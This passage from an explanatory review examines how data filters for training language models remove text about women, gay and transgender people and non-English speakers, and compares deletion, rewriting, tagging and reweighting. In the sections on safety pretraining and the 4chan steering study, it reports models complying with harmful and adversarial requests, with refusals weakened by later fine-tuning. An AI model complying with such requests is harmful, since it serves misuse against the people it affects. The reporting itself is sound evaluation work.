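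The list also tended to remove long pages. Going by the sizes that Dodge and colleagues give for C4 with and without this filter, it removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (under 8%), but these contained 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (21%). The average removed page had about 1,400 tokens, and the average remaining page had about 430.

Probability could explain much of this. Suppose a listed word turns up once in every 10,000 words of harmless prose. A page of 500 words then has about a 5% chance of containing one, and a page of 5,000 words about 39%. Court judgments, novels and medical reviews are long, so they have a high chance of containing a listed word even if nothing in them is offensive. Some pornographic pages are long too, and Dodge and colleagues didn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

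Developers can avoid this problem by counting matches in proportion to a text's length. Arnett and colleagues mention that the developers of ROOTS, a dataset used to train the multilingual model BLOOM, removed pages with a high ratio of words associated with pornographic spam. Such a filter would keep a long judgment that mentions "rape" twice but might still remove a short testimony that does the same.

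As a side effect, C4's filter changed how T5, a Google model trained on the dataset, processes the word "sex". A program called a tokenizer splits text into pieces before a language model processes it. Google's researchers built T5's tokenizer from the filtered version of C4, which contained no page with the word "sex". Dodge and colleagues found that the tokenizer splits the word into "s" and "ex".

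### Pages about gay and lesbian people

Dodge and colleagues also checked whether the list removed pages about some groups more than others. They searched for 22 patterns, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "African American", and compared how often each one occurred on removed pages with how often it would have occurred there by chance. Their measure was *pointwise mutual information*:

*PMI = log [P(mentioned and removed) ÷ (P(mentioned) × P(removed))]*

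The measure is zero if mentioning a group makes no difference to a page's chance of removal, and positive if it raises that chance. The values were highest for words about sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", and lower for those about racial and ethnic groups.

The researchers then read random samples of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these inoffensive pages were about same-sex marriage or dating, and the filter may have removed some of them because "same-sex" contains "sex".

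These figures also mean that most of the removed pages were offensive or sexual. The filter's precision was 78% for pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 64% for those that mentioned "gay", far better than the 15% in the earlier example of a filter for rare harmful pages. "Lesbian" is a popular label on pornographic sites, so many of the pages with the word were presumably pornography.

But precision doesn't show how much of the harmless writing about lesbians the filter removed, because that also depends on how many harmless pages it kept, which Dodge and colleagues don't report. The samples were also small, apparently 50 pages for each word, so the true share of removed pages that were harmless could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from about 24% to 50% for "gay".

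### Why quality filters remove more men

Stranisci and Hardmeier broke down the results of their seven-filter experiment by people's gender and origin, which they looked up in Wikidata, an online database that covers millions of notable people. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
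|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase terms | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

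Of the five filters meant to catch harmful text, four removed text about Western women most often, and the fifth removed text about post-colonial women most often. The difference was negligible with Perspective, but the fastText classifier and profanity-check removed text about Western women three to four times as often as text about Western men.

Part of the gap comes from real pornography. Among Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which wasn't in the top five for Western women in the full samples. Men's occupations looked much the same before and after filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing some of this text may do no harm, though it still makes certain groups of women rarer in the data.

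Other removals are harder to defend. The five Hatebase terms that matched most often included "married to" and "of white", which can appear in ordinary biographies and descriptions of color. If writers mention the marriages of famous women more often than those of famous men, filtering on "married to" would remove more text about women, even if it contained no insults. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

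Both quality filters removed men more often than women, and on a much larger scale than the harm filters. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. By the rates in the table, the word list alone would reduce that share to 21.2%, and the Reddit-based quality filter alone would raise it to 24.7%. A developer who used both would therefore end up with a higher share of women than before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering for harm increases women's underrepresentation. That is correct for each harm filter, but a whole pipeline could easily have the opposite effect.

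Stranisci and Hardmeier don't explain the quality filters' preference. It may depend on subjects that men dominate, such as sport, and on how closely pages on those subjects resemble Wikipedia or popular Reddit links. A larger share of women also doesn't guarantee that the right pages survive. A quality filter could keep thousands of articles about actresses and still drop a forum where women discuss endometriosis. The experiment wouldn't detect that loss, because the women on the forum are not in Wikidata.

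### The audit of June 2026

In a second study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) looked at words for groups as well as names. They took sentences that mention gender or a region of the world, again from an August 2024 Common Crawl release, and ran four pretraining filters over them. They also tested three *guardrails*, which are models that check a chatbot's input and output while people are using it.

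| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Hatebase terms | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
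| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Shutterstock's list and all three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often. Of the other three filters, the Hatebase terms and Dolma's classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, flagged almost nothing. The researchers write that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups, but their figures for these three don't support that.

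The rates are much higher than the 1.6% to 4.2% that Stranisci and Hardmeier found for the same word list, because the new study calculates its rates only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The 76.8% therefore doesn't mean that a developer who uses the list loses three quarters of all sentences about transgender people.

The rates in the table don't prove that the list removes transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Suppose a crawl has 10,000 sentences about each group, and the four filters together flag 100 transgender and 200 cisgender sentences. At the table's rates, the list flagged about 77 of the first group and 97 of the second, so it would have removed fewer sentences about transgender people despite its higher rate for them. The list may well remove more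 transgender mentions in practice, given how strongly it reacts to sexual vocabulary, but Stranisci and colleagues would need to count the unflagged sentences about each group to show it.

The published rates also don't quite fit the description of the sample. Each sentence should have been flagged by at least one of the four filters, so their rates should add up to at least 100%, but for men they add up to only 77%. Perhaps the researchers used different thresholds at different steps, or some unflagged sentences ended up in the calculation.

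The most extreme result concerns Central America. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, Shutterstock's list flagged 99.3% of those that mention the region, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, against 26.2% for other regions. The Hatebase terms flagged only 0.2%. Varied writing about Honduras or Costa Rica is unlikely to be flagged as sexual this often. It is more likely that one passage occurs many times, such as a menu on a pornographic site that lists women by nationality. The researchers don't mention removing duplicates, but most developers do, which would remove much of this material before a harm filter ran.

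### What two readers would have kept

The researchers also asked two linguistics students to read 500 of the sentences and say whether they would remove each one, and what harm could come from keeping or removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged.

Some of the flagged sentences were clearly harmless. One came from a review that praised two film characters, a "baby dyke" and a drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. Another explained how doctors scrape a little skin off a wart to examine it. Of the four filters, only Dolma's classifier flagged the wart sentence.

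The 88.5% isn't an error rate for ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. When two systems disagree, one of them must be wrong, so such a sample contains more mistakes than a random one. The students also saw only single sentences, and a harmless sentence can come from a page that a careful reader would remove.

Two people can't represent everyone's judgement either. The students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, which is only moderate agreement. They marked 41 sentences for removal, including an advertisement for women who perform on webcams, because the sentences treated sex workers as goods. They marked 22 for keeping, including an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad", because removal would make sex workers less visible. Many readers would struggle to explain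 why the two advertisements were treated differently.

Asking about both kinds of harm was still a good idea. Crowdworkers who label text for a toxicity classifier usually answer only whether it is offensive, so they can't record that an offensive sentence is also valuable testimony. The students cited first-person testimony as a reason to keep 16 sentences and practical information as a reason to keep 76. A developer could turn those reasons into written exceptions, much as YouTube did for documentaries. The "topical" label in Mendu and colleagues' rubric already works like this, although their filter still had trouble with news reports of hate speech.

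### Alternatives to deletion

A platform can also keep material that is hard to judge and limit the harm it does. By 2020, YouTube showed a warning before Abbas's old videos of police brutality and asked viewers to confirm that they wanted to watch. Developers have tried similar measures with training data, and some have changed the text itself.

Arnett and colleagues wanted to use books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries, many of them full of prejudice. They needed to keep some of the offensive passages because text old enough to be free of copyright is scarce. They had a language model, Llama 3.1, score passages from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice: racial, sexual, religious and against disabled people. A passage that mentions a stereotype objectively scores 0, and one that openly promotes hatred scores 3, so the scale includes a version of the distinction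 between mention and use. The researchers also told the model to ignore the mere presence of slurs and judge the attitude of the text.

They then added up the five scores. If the total was 7 or more, they instructed Llama 3.1 to rewrite the passage, removing the toxicity but keeping the style. If the total was 4 to 6, or any single score was 3, they added a content warning explaining why the passage may be harmful. They left all other passages unchanged.

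Because no category can score more than 3, a passage needs points in at least three categories to reach the threshold of 7. A tract that promotes only racial hatred therefore scores 3 and stays in the data with a warning, while a violent story with some racism and some religious prejudice could be rewritten.

Rewriting is also risky for historical text. When a passage contained nothing except a toxic belief, the model rewrote all of it "in an anti-toxic manner". A newspaper editorial from 1890 that defends segregation could turn into one that opposes it. A language model trained on the rewritten editorials would learn false information about what newspapers printed in 1890. The warning seems better here because it leaves the original text intact.

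The work so far shows that the sorting is feasible. Arnett and colleagues trained a small classifier to imitate Llama 3.1's scores, and it labelled 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, compared with 205 minutes for Llama 3.1. Its accuracy, weighted so that rare scores count properly, was between 70% and 75% in each category. But this accuracy only measures agreement with Llama 3.1, which was very sensitive to any description of violence and which the researchers had compared with human judgements on only about 15 passages. They didn't train a language model on the resulting data, so it is unknown whether the warnings or the rewriting make a model safer.

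In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models on data that included rewritten web pages. They scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a version of Llama 3.1 rephrase the moderately unsafe ones in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons, adding context about why the subject is sensitive. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into short moral lessons.

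To test the result, they trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They taught each one to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then trained it a little further on mathematics problems. Extra training like this often weakens a model's refusals, even though the problems are harmless. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with afterwards.

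| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rephrased pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 23.0% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model slightly easier to misuse, whereas adding rephrased pages made it harder. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep difficult subjects in the data, but it is weaker evidence that rephrasing preserves what was valuable about the original pages. Maini and colleagues found that their models did about as well as ordinary ones on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests contain little of the kind of history and testimony found in the rephrased pages.

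The researchers' own example is worrying because the rephrasing seems to remove facts that would teach a model about lynching. The original page captions a postcard of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. It explains that the three victims were Black and that Americans bought such postcards as souvenirs. In the rephrased version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent replies that some people long ago did "very hurtful things to others". In the part of the conversation that the researchers print, neither speaker mentions Duluth, 1920, the souvenirs or the race of the victims.

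Tagging keeps the original words. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random places in unsafe text, so that the model learned to associate the marker with such text. When the trained model writes, a program compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. With this addition, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 23.0% to 8.3%. The markers were less effective when added only after pretraining, with about 30% of the requests succeeding. Arnett and colleagues note that Google tried a related idea with PaLM 2, using Perspective's scores to add control markers to part of its data.

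Tagging depends on a classifier, which can mislabel harmless text. If it marks a survivor's account of abuse as unsafe, the model can still learn from the account, but the program will steer it away from writing anything similar, which could make it less helpful to another survivor. Maini and colleagues tested for excessive caution with 300 harmless requests that look harmful and found no increase in refusals, although their introduction mentions a modest one. The protection also disappears if someone runs the model without the extra program, which is easy with a model that anyone can download.

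Developers can also delete the harmful material and then correct the balance of what remains, a method called *reweighting*. In 2022, OpenAI described how it used this method on the training images for DALL-E 2, its image generator. After filtering out sexual and violent images, the company found that a model trained on the filtered set produced more pictures of men and fewer of women than one trained on the full set. The filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often, that the filter's classifiers were biased, or both.

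Reweighting makes some of the remaining examples count more during training. If a filter keeps 86 of 100 pictures of women and 94 of 100 pictures of men, the developer can give each remaining picture of a woman a weight of 1.16 (100 ÷ 86) and each remaining picture of a man a weight of 1.06 (100 ÷ 94). Both groups then count as much as they did before filtering. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell filtered from unfiltered data and gave more weight to images that resembled the missing ones, without sorting them by gender. Afterwards, the weighted frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values.

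OpenAI acknowledged that counting words in captions is only an indirect test of bias. Giving more weight to the remaining pictures of women also restores their number but not their variety. If the filter had removed every picture of breast cancer symptoms, as Instagram's software removed the post from Brazil, extra weight on portraits and holiday snaps could not replace them.

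## Do rules made for English fail in other languages?

Developers built and tested most of the filters described so far on English text. Platforms had to moderate other languages years earlier, and two cases involving Meta show several ways this can go wrong.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, after protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem, Hamas fired rockets at Israel and Israel bombed Gaza. Civil society groups wrote to Meta saying it was restricting Palestinians' posts while leaving up antisemitism and incitement. The Oversight Board called for an independent review, and Meta hired the consultancy BSR to carry it out.

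In September 2022, BSR reported that Meta had wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, and had more often failed to remove harmful content in Hebrew. Meta made both kinds of error in both languages, though. It left up some praise of Hamas and removed some Israelis' harmless posts.

Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the violence. Without a classifier, a harmful post usually stays up until somebody reports it, so most of the resulting errors are false negatives. The lack of a classifier therefore explains the Hebrew errors better than the Arabic ones.

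Spoken Arabic varies widely between countries, and BSR suspected that Meta had sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect well. Meta's classifiers learned from reviewers' decisions, so they probably reproduced any misreadings, much as toxicity classifiers reproduced crowdworkers' misreadings of African American English. Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so a Hebrew reviewer is likely to know both the language and the context.

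A blocklist caused one of the worst mistakes. A worker at an outsourcing company who was copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade added #AlAqsa to the hashtags that Meta blocked. This hid the hashtag from search results while people were using it to post about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, which Israeli police had entered a few days earlier. BSR recommended that Meta's own employees approve such additions.

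BSR presented the dialect problem as a possible cause for Meta to investigate. It published no error rates because Meta's data wasn't good enough for formal disclosure. Nobody knew how much of the Arabic and Hebrew content broke the rules. If Arabic speakers posted more borderline content, equally accurate moderators would still have made more mistakes in Arabic.

Meta's rules gave a reason to expect more borderline posts from Palestinians. Meta bans praise of organisations on its list of dangerous groups, which included Hamas, the group that governed Gaza. Palestinians who praised something their government had done could therefore break a rule that hardly affected Israelis.

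### One word with many meanings

The Arabic word "shaheed" shows how a rule can cause mistakes even when reviewers understand the language perfectly. People use the word for someone who dies in a war, an accident, a natural disaster or a terrorist attack. It is also a first name and a surname, and many other languages have borrowed it. New Zealand's government has used the plural, "shuhada", for the victims of the Christchurch mosque shooting.

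Meta treated "shaheed" as equivalent to "martyr", and therefore as praise whenever it referred to a person on the company's list. The usual exceptions for news and neutral discussion didn't apply. Meta told the Oversight Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The company began reconsidering the rule in 2020 but couldn't agree on a new one, so in February 2023 it asked the Board for advice.

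The Oversight Board's *Referring to designated dangerous individuals as "Shaheed"*, published in March 2024, includes the example of a resident complaining about the state of a road whose name contains "shaheed" and the name of a person on the list. Under the rule, even a reviewer who lived on that road would have to remove the post.

The rule also made mistakes more likely with posts it didn't cover. Someone might call a relative killed in a terrorist attack "shaheed" and condemn the attackers by name. Meta allowed such posts, but a reviewer or classifier that had learned to associate the word with violations could easily remove them.

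After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word, and only two supported Hamas. This is weaker evidence against the ban than it seems, because the study could include only posts that Meta had left up. Nearly all of these posts described Palestinian casualties without mentioning anyone on the list, so the ban didn't apply to them.

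A minority of the Board wanted to keep the ban or loosen it less. Some argued that terrorist organisations use the word to glorify attackers, which can attract recruits. Others preferred caution because nobody had adequate data on either the harm or the number of wrongful removals. The advocacy group CyberWell warned in *Shaheed* (2024) that a looser rule could lead to real-world harm, and urged Meta to improve enforcement against posts that glorify violence.

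The majority recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signals: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list. Even then, news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation should stay up. Meta had proposed six signals, including military language. It tested the shorter list on real posts from markets where the word is common and accepted it in July 2024. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), which gave no figures, initial results suggested that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful posts without restricting speech too much.

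The Board's data team later measured the effect. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports that the daily number of posts that used the word and received more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. The increase suggests that the old rule had suppressed a good deal of widely read speech. But the figure doesn't show how many of the extra posts were harmless, and news from the region can also change how often people use the word.

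These problems need different fixes, since a Hebrew classifier would not have protected the complaint about the road and a better rule on "shaheed" would not have found incitement in Hebrew. Developers who filter training data in many languages can run into any of these problems, and they also use a filter that platforms don't apply to posts in the same way.

### Discarded as not English

A developer building an English dataset first has to find the English pages. A *language identifier* estimates how likely a text is to be in each language, usually from short sequences of letters, and the developer discards pages that score too low for English. A word list or toxicity classifier never sees those pages. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected the cut-offs that developers had used:

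| Dataset or model | Language identifier | Minimum score for English |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | langdetect | 0.99 |
| Multilingual C4 | CLD3 | 0.70 |
| RefinedWeb | fastText | 0.65 |
| LLaMA | fastText | 0.50 |
| The Pile | CLD2 | 0.50 |

Suppose a clinic in Manila publishes advice in English and repeats each paragraph in Tagalog. The language identifier gives the whole page one score, and that score could well fall below the 0.99 cutoff. C4 would then exclude the English advice along with the Tagalog.

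C4 contains very little text from some countries with many English speakers. Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 sampled C4 pages were hosted. For every 1,000 pages hosted in the United States, about 34 were hosted in India, one in the Philippines, 0.6 in Pakistan and 0.3 in Nigeria. A Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia, so these figures probably understate how much of C4 people in those countries wrote. They also don't show whether the missing pages failed the language test, failed another filter, or were never in the crawl.

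Lucy and colleagues tested the filters more directly, using information about the people behind the pages. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted topics, occupations and places from those pages. They then scored another page from each site with four language identifiers and six quality filters. In a manual check of 200 websites, their method assigned the right country to 91%.

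Several of the filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. When the researchers removed the pages that the language identifier CLD2 scored lowest, a page from Eastern Asia was 2.4 times as likely to be removed as one from Northern Europe. This was partly because 29% of the Eastern Asian websites belonged to a group about industrial equipment, whose pages scored badly everywhere. But after the researchers accounted for topic and length, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four language identifiers.

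They read some of the paragraphs that the identifiers had labelled as not English. Some were in English but full of names of products, people or places, while others really were in another language, as on the clinic's page. Discarding pages that mix languages isn't clearly a mistake if the developer wants only English, but scoring each paragraph separately could keep the English ones.

Removal rates also varied by occupation. A set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher, which check things such as length, repetition and symbols, removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and 16% of counsellors'. A copy of GPT-3's quality filter, set to remove a tenth of all pages, removed a third of home inspectors' pages. Pages from poorer countries did not score significantly worse than those from richer ones, and individuals' pages survived more often than organisations', which surprised the researchers.

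C4's cut-off of 0.99 may be less severe than it looks. In a study by Lucy and colleagues, langdetect gave more than 90% of pages nearly the same score, so they could test it as a filter only by removing the other 8.7%. This removed 11% of production designers' pages and 4% of pages by people who called themselves witches. If the common score is above 0.99, as seems likely, C4's rule would remove no larger a share of similar pages.

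However, the researchers studied only pages that fastText had already rated at least 50% likely to be English, so their figures leave out the English pages that scored lowest. They also tested each filter alone, whereas a developer normally uses several.

### Thresholds set by speakers

Many filtering rules in a multilingual dataset need a different threshold for each language. BigScience, an open collaboration of more than a thousand people, asked speakers of the languages to choose the thresholds for its dataset, ROOTS. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset, which BigScience used to train the model BLOOM. ROOTS covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. About 62% of the data came from sources that participants had selected and documented, and the rest came from a web crawl.

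For the crawl, native speakers set limits on features such as repetition, special characters and length. One rule required pages to contain enough words like "the" and "of", because pages written to attract search engines often consist of keywords with few such words between them. A tool showed the speakers which pages each limit would remove, so they could adjust the limit before anyone applied it to the whole crawl.

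They also wrote the lists of flagged words. BigScience told them to look for words typical of pornographic spam, not general sexual vocabulary, and to miss some spam rather than remove good pages. Shutterstock's list came with no such instruction.

The combined filters removed very different shares of the crawl:

| Language | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| Bengali | 48.8% |
| Hindi | 25.7% |
| Chinese | 23.1% |
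| Vietnamese | 21.3% |
| Catalan | 21.1% |
| Arabic | 20.3% |
| English | 17.2% |
| French | 17.0% |
| Spanish | 16.9% |
| Urdu | 15.8% |
| Portuguese | 12.6% |
| Indonesian | 10.4% |
| Basque | 5.2% |

The Bengali crawl may have contained far more spam than the Basque one, or the Bengali speakers may have been stricter. Laurençon and colleagues don't report how many of the removed pages were good, or what a single set of thresholds for all languages would have removed.

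The method also gave languages without reviewers less text, though it protected them from badly chosen filters. BigScience used the crawl only in the 13 languages for which speakers had supplied settings, so more than 30 others had to rely on the selected sources. African languages made up just 0.4 gigabytes of the 1.6-terabyte dataset.

A native speaker doesn't necessarily know every variety of a language. BigScience chose one set of thresholds for Arabic, so a Moroccan participant might have judged Palestinian pages. BSR suspected the same mismatch at Meta. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that their sources still over-represent privileged voices and varieties of language.

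### 1,811 languages and nine toxicity filters

Newer datasets cover so many languages that recruiting reviewers for each would be very hard. *FineWeb2* (2025) argues that designing a pipeline by hand for every language doesn't scale and that a fixed pipeline risks filtering some languages inappropriately. It adapts the filters automatically, using statistics from each language. This makes sense for a rule about word length, since a limit set for English would treat ordinary German compounds as errors. But word-length statistics can't show whether "shaheed" is praise or part of a road's name.

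The developers also released the data after removing duplicates but before most of the filtering. Speakers of any included language can therefore check what the later steps removed, even if nobody consulted them beforehand.

*Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) describes a quality filter and a dataset in 20 languages produced with it. In tests on individual languages, models trained on the selected text performed about as well as the baseline while using as little as 15% of the tokens. This is good evidence that the filter finds useful text in languages other than English. But it provides little evidence about the harmless text that the filter discards, because a model can do well on a test of general knowledge without having read any local slang or testimony.

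Harm filters cover fewer languages. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, counts 1,811 languages in the training data, but the developers filtered for toxicity in only nine: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. The other 1,802 had no toxicity classifier, much like Hebrew on Facebook in 2021. Abuse in those languages is more likely to stay in the data, but harmless text also isn't removed by a bad classifier.

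The Apertus developers trained a separate classifier for each of the nine languages. Most of their examples came from historical books and newspapers that Arnett and colleagues had scored with Llama 3.1. Arnett and colleagues created that dataset because classifiers trained on modern web pages did badly on old documents. The Apertus developers did the reverse, training mostly on old documents and using the classifiers on modern web pages. They also trained the Chinese classifier on comments labelled for toxicity related to sexuality.

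The developers counted any passage with a score above zero as toxic. Arnett and colleagues had found Llama 3.1 very sensitive to descriptions of violence, so the classifiers may have learned to flag war reporting. The developers kept the version of each classifier that was most accurate on held-out examples, but that accuracy would not reveal this mistake because the examples had the same kind of labels.

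The developers then removed the 5% of pages with the highest toxicity scores in each language. A fixed share is simple, but languages may differ in how much toxic text their pages contain. Suppose 1% of the pages in one language are toxic and 10% in another. Even a classifier that ranked every page perfectly would remove four harmless pages for each toxic one in the first language, and would leave half of the toxic pages in the second. The developers didn't report precision or recall for any of the nine languages when they described the filter, but they published the classifiers, so others can measure both.

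*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that filters that use one detector for many languages can misclassify local idioms, reclaimed slurs and signs of dialect. Replacing the detector with a large language model may not solve this, since the survey also reports poor calibration and cultural mismatches when these models judge toxicity across languages.

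### Does local review reduce errors?

Speakers of a language probably choose better thresholds than outsiders, but neither BigScience nor Meta has shown this. BigScience published what its reviewers removed, but their decisions were not independently checked. In November 2024, three and a half years after the violence in Gaza, Meta began sending Arabic posts to moderators who probably understand the dialect. In its final update on BSR's recommendations, Meta (2025) expects fewer errors as a result but gives no measurement. It has also declined to publish the accuracy of its classifiers by language.

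The best evidence that local knowledge helps is the experiment in which crowdworkers called fewer African American English tweets offensive once they knew the dialect and had some guidance. Those workers labelled single tweets, though, and didn't choose thresholds. Meta's change to the "shaheed" rule had a measurable effect, but it altered what the rule prohibited, so the result doesn't show what better-matched reviewers would have achieved under the old rule.

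A developer could test local review by filtering the same crawl twice, once with thresholds shared across languages and once with settings chosen by speakers of the language. Other speakers would then label random samples of the removed and kept pages without knowing which settings produced which result. In Bengali, a few hundred labels would be enough to show whether the pages BigScience removed, nearly half of the crawl, were mostly spam.

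## What does removing harmful text do to the finished model?

When Meta loosened its rule on "shaheed", the Oversight Board's data team counted the increase in widely viewed posts that used the word. Platforms generally judge removal this way, by its effect on what people see. AI developers can test filtering more directly by training one model on all of the text and another on the filtered text, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the two.

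The test is expensive, so researchers mostly run it on small models. EleutherAI had a $476,000 computing contract to pretrain the models in its biology-filtering study, and those models are far smaller than the ones behind current chatbots.

### Toxic text as teaching material

Training a model on less abuse makes it produce less abuse, as expected. But in 2023 Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text also made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects. This result fits Meta's reason for filtering Llama 2 so lightly, which was that it wanted a model useful for detecting hate speech.

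Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that the trade-off changes once developers take post-training into account. Few people use a model straight after pretraining. Developers may find toxicity easier to suppress later if the model has learned a clear concept of it.

Their reasoning starts from the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. The researchers define a concept's *entanglement* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

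*entanglement of concept i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j*

Here each v is a direction of length 1, so the measure runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). If toxicity overlaps with, say, medical vocabulary, suppressing toxicity will also disturb what the model writes about medicine. In a toy model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. The difference shrank as the researchers added examples.

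The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model. Each version was trained on the same set of about 20 billion tokens from C4, plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. Afterwards they tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including *steering*, which shifts some of a model's activations away from the toxicity direction while it generates text, and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

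The table gives average Perspective scores, from 0 to 100, for text the models wrote in response to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, many about minorities. *Loss* measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
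| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Untreated, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the C4 model, but any of the treatments made it the less toxic of the two. Among the steered models, toxicity rose again once 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

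Comparing the two models at the same steering strength is a little unfair, because medium and strong steering damaged the 4chan model more. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the C4 model under strong steering, since their losses are nearly equal. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model still scored much better, at 8.2 against 19.8 (lower is better). On a second set of prompts, it scored 14.3 and the C4 model scored 13.3, so it had no advantage there.

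Li and colleagues also tried to get harmful answers from the models with 200 adversarial prompts. Under strong steering, 46% of the prompts worked on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The difference of 15 prompts could be due to chance.

The researchers present their result as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, which is too strong a claim for a test of a one-billion-parameter model and one forum. The benefit also depends on the later steering, and anyone who runs an open-weight model without it gets the more toxic version. 4chan posts are also very different from the harmless pages that filters remove by mistake. A survivor's testimony might teach a model about abuse better or worse than raw abuse does, but this experiment doesn't show which.

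### Filtering out hazardous biology

Filters aimed at dangerous knowledge have worked better. EleutherAI tried to keep knowledge of weapons-related biology out of models without damaging the rest of their knowledge. It targeted papers on subjects that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

The researchers built the blocklist by having a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers, then dropping terms that were too common in general biology. The full filter sends documents with two matches to a classifier, while a cruder version removes them outright.

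The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens formed a separate stage with more scientific papers and question-and-answer text. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage and 9.36% from the final stage. Adding the classifier reduced the share removed from the final stage to 4.96%.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

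| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Hazard test, options shown | Hazard test, answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
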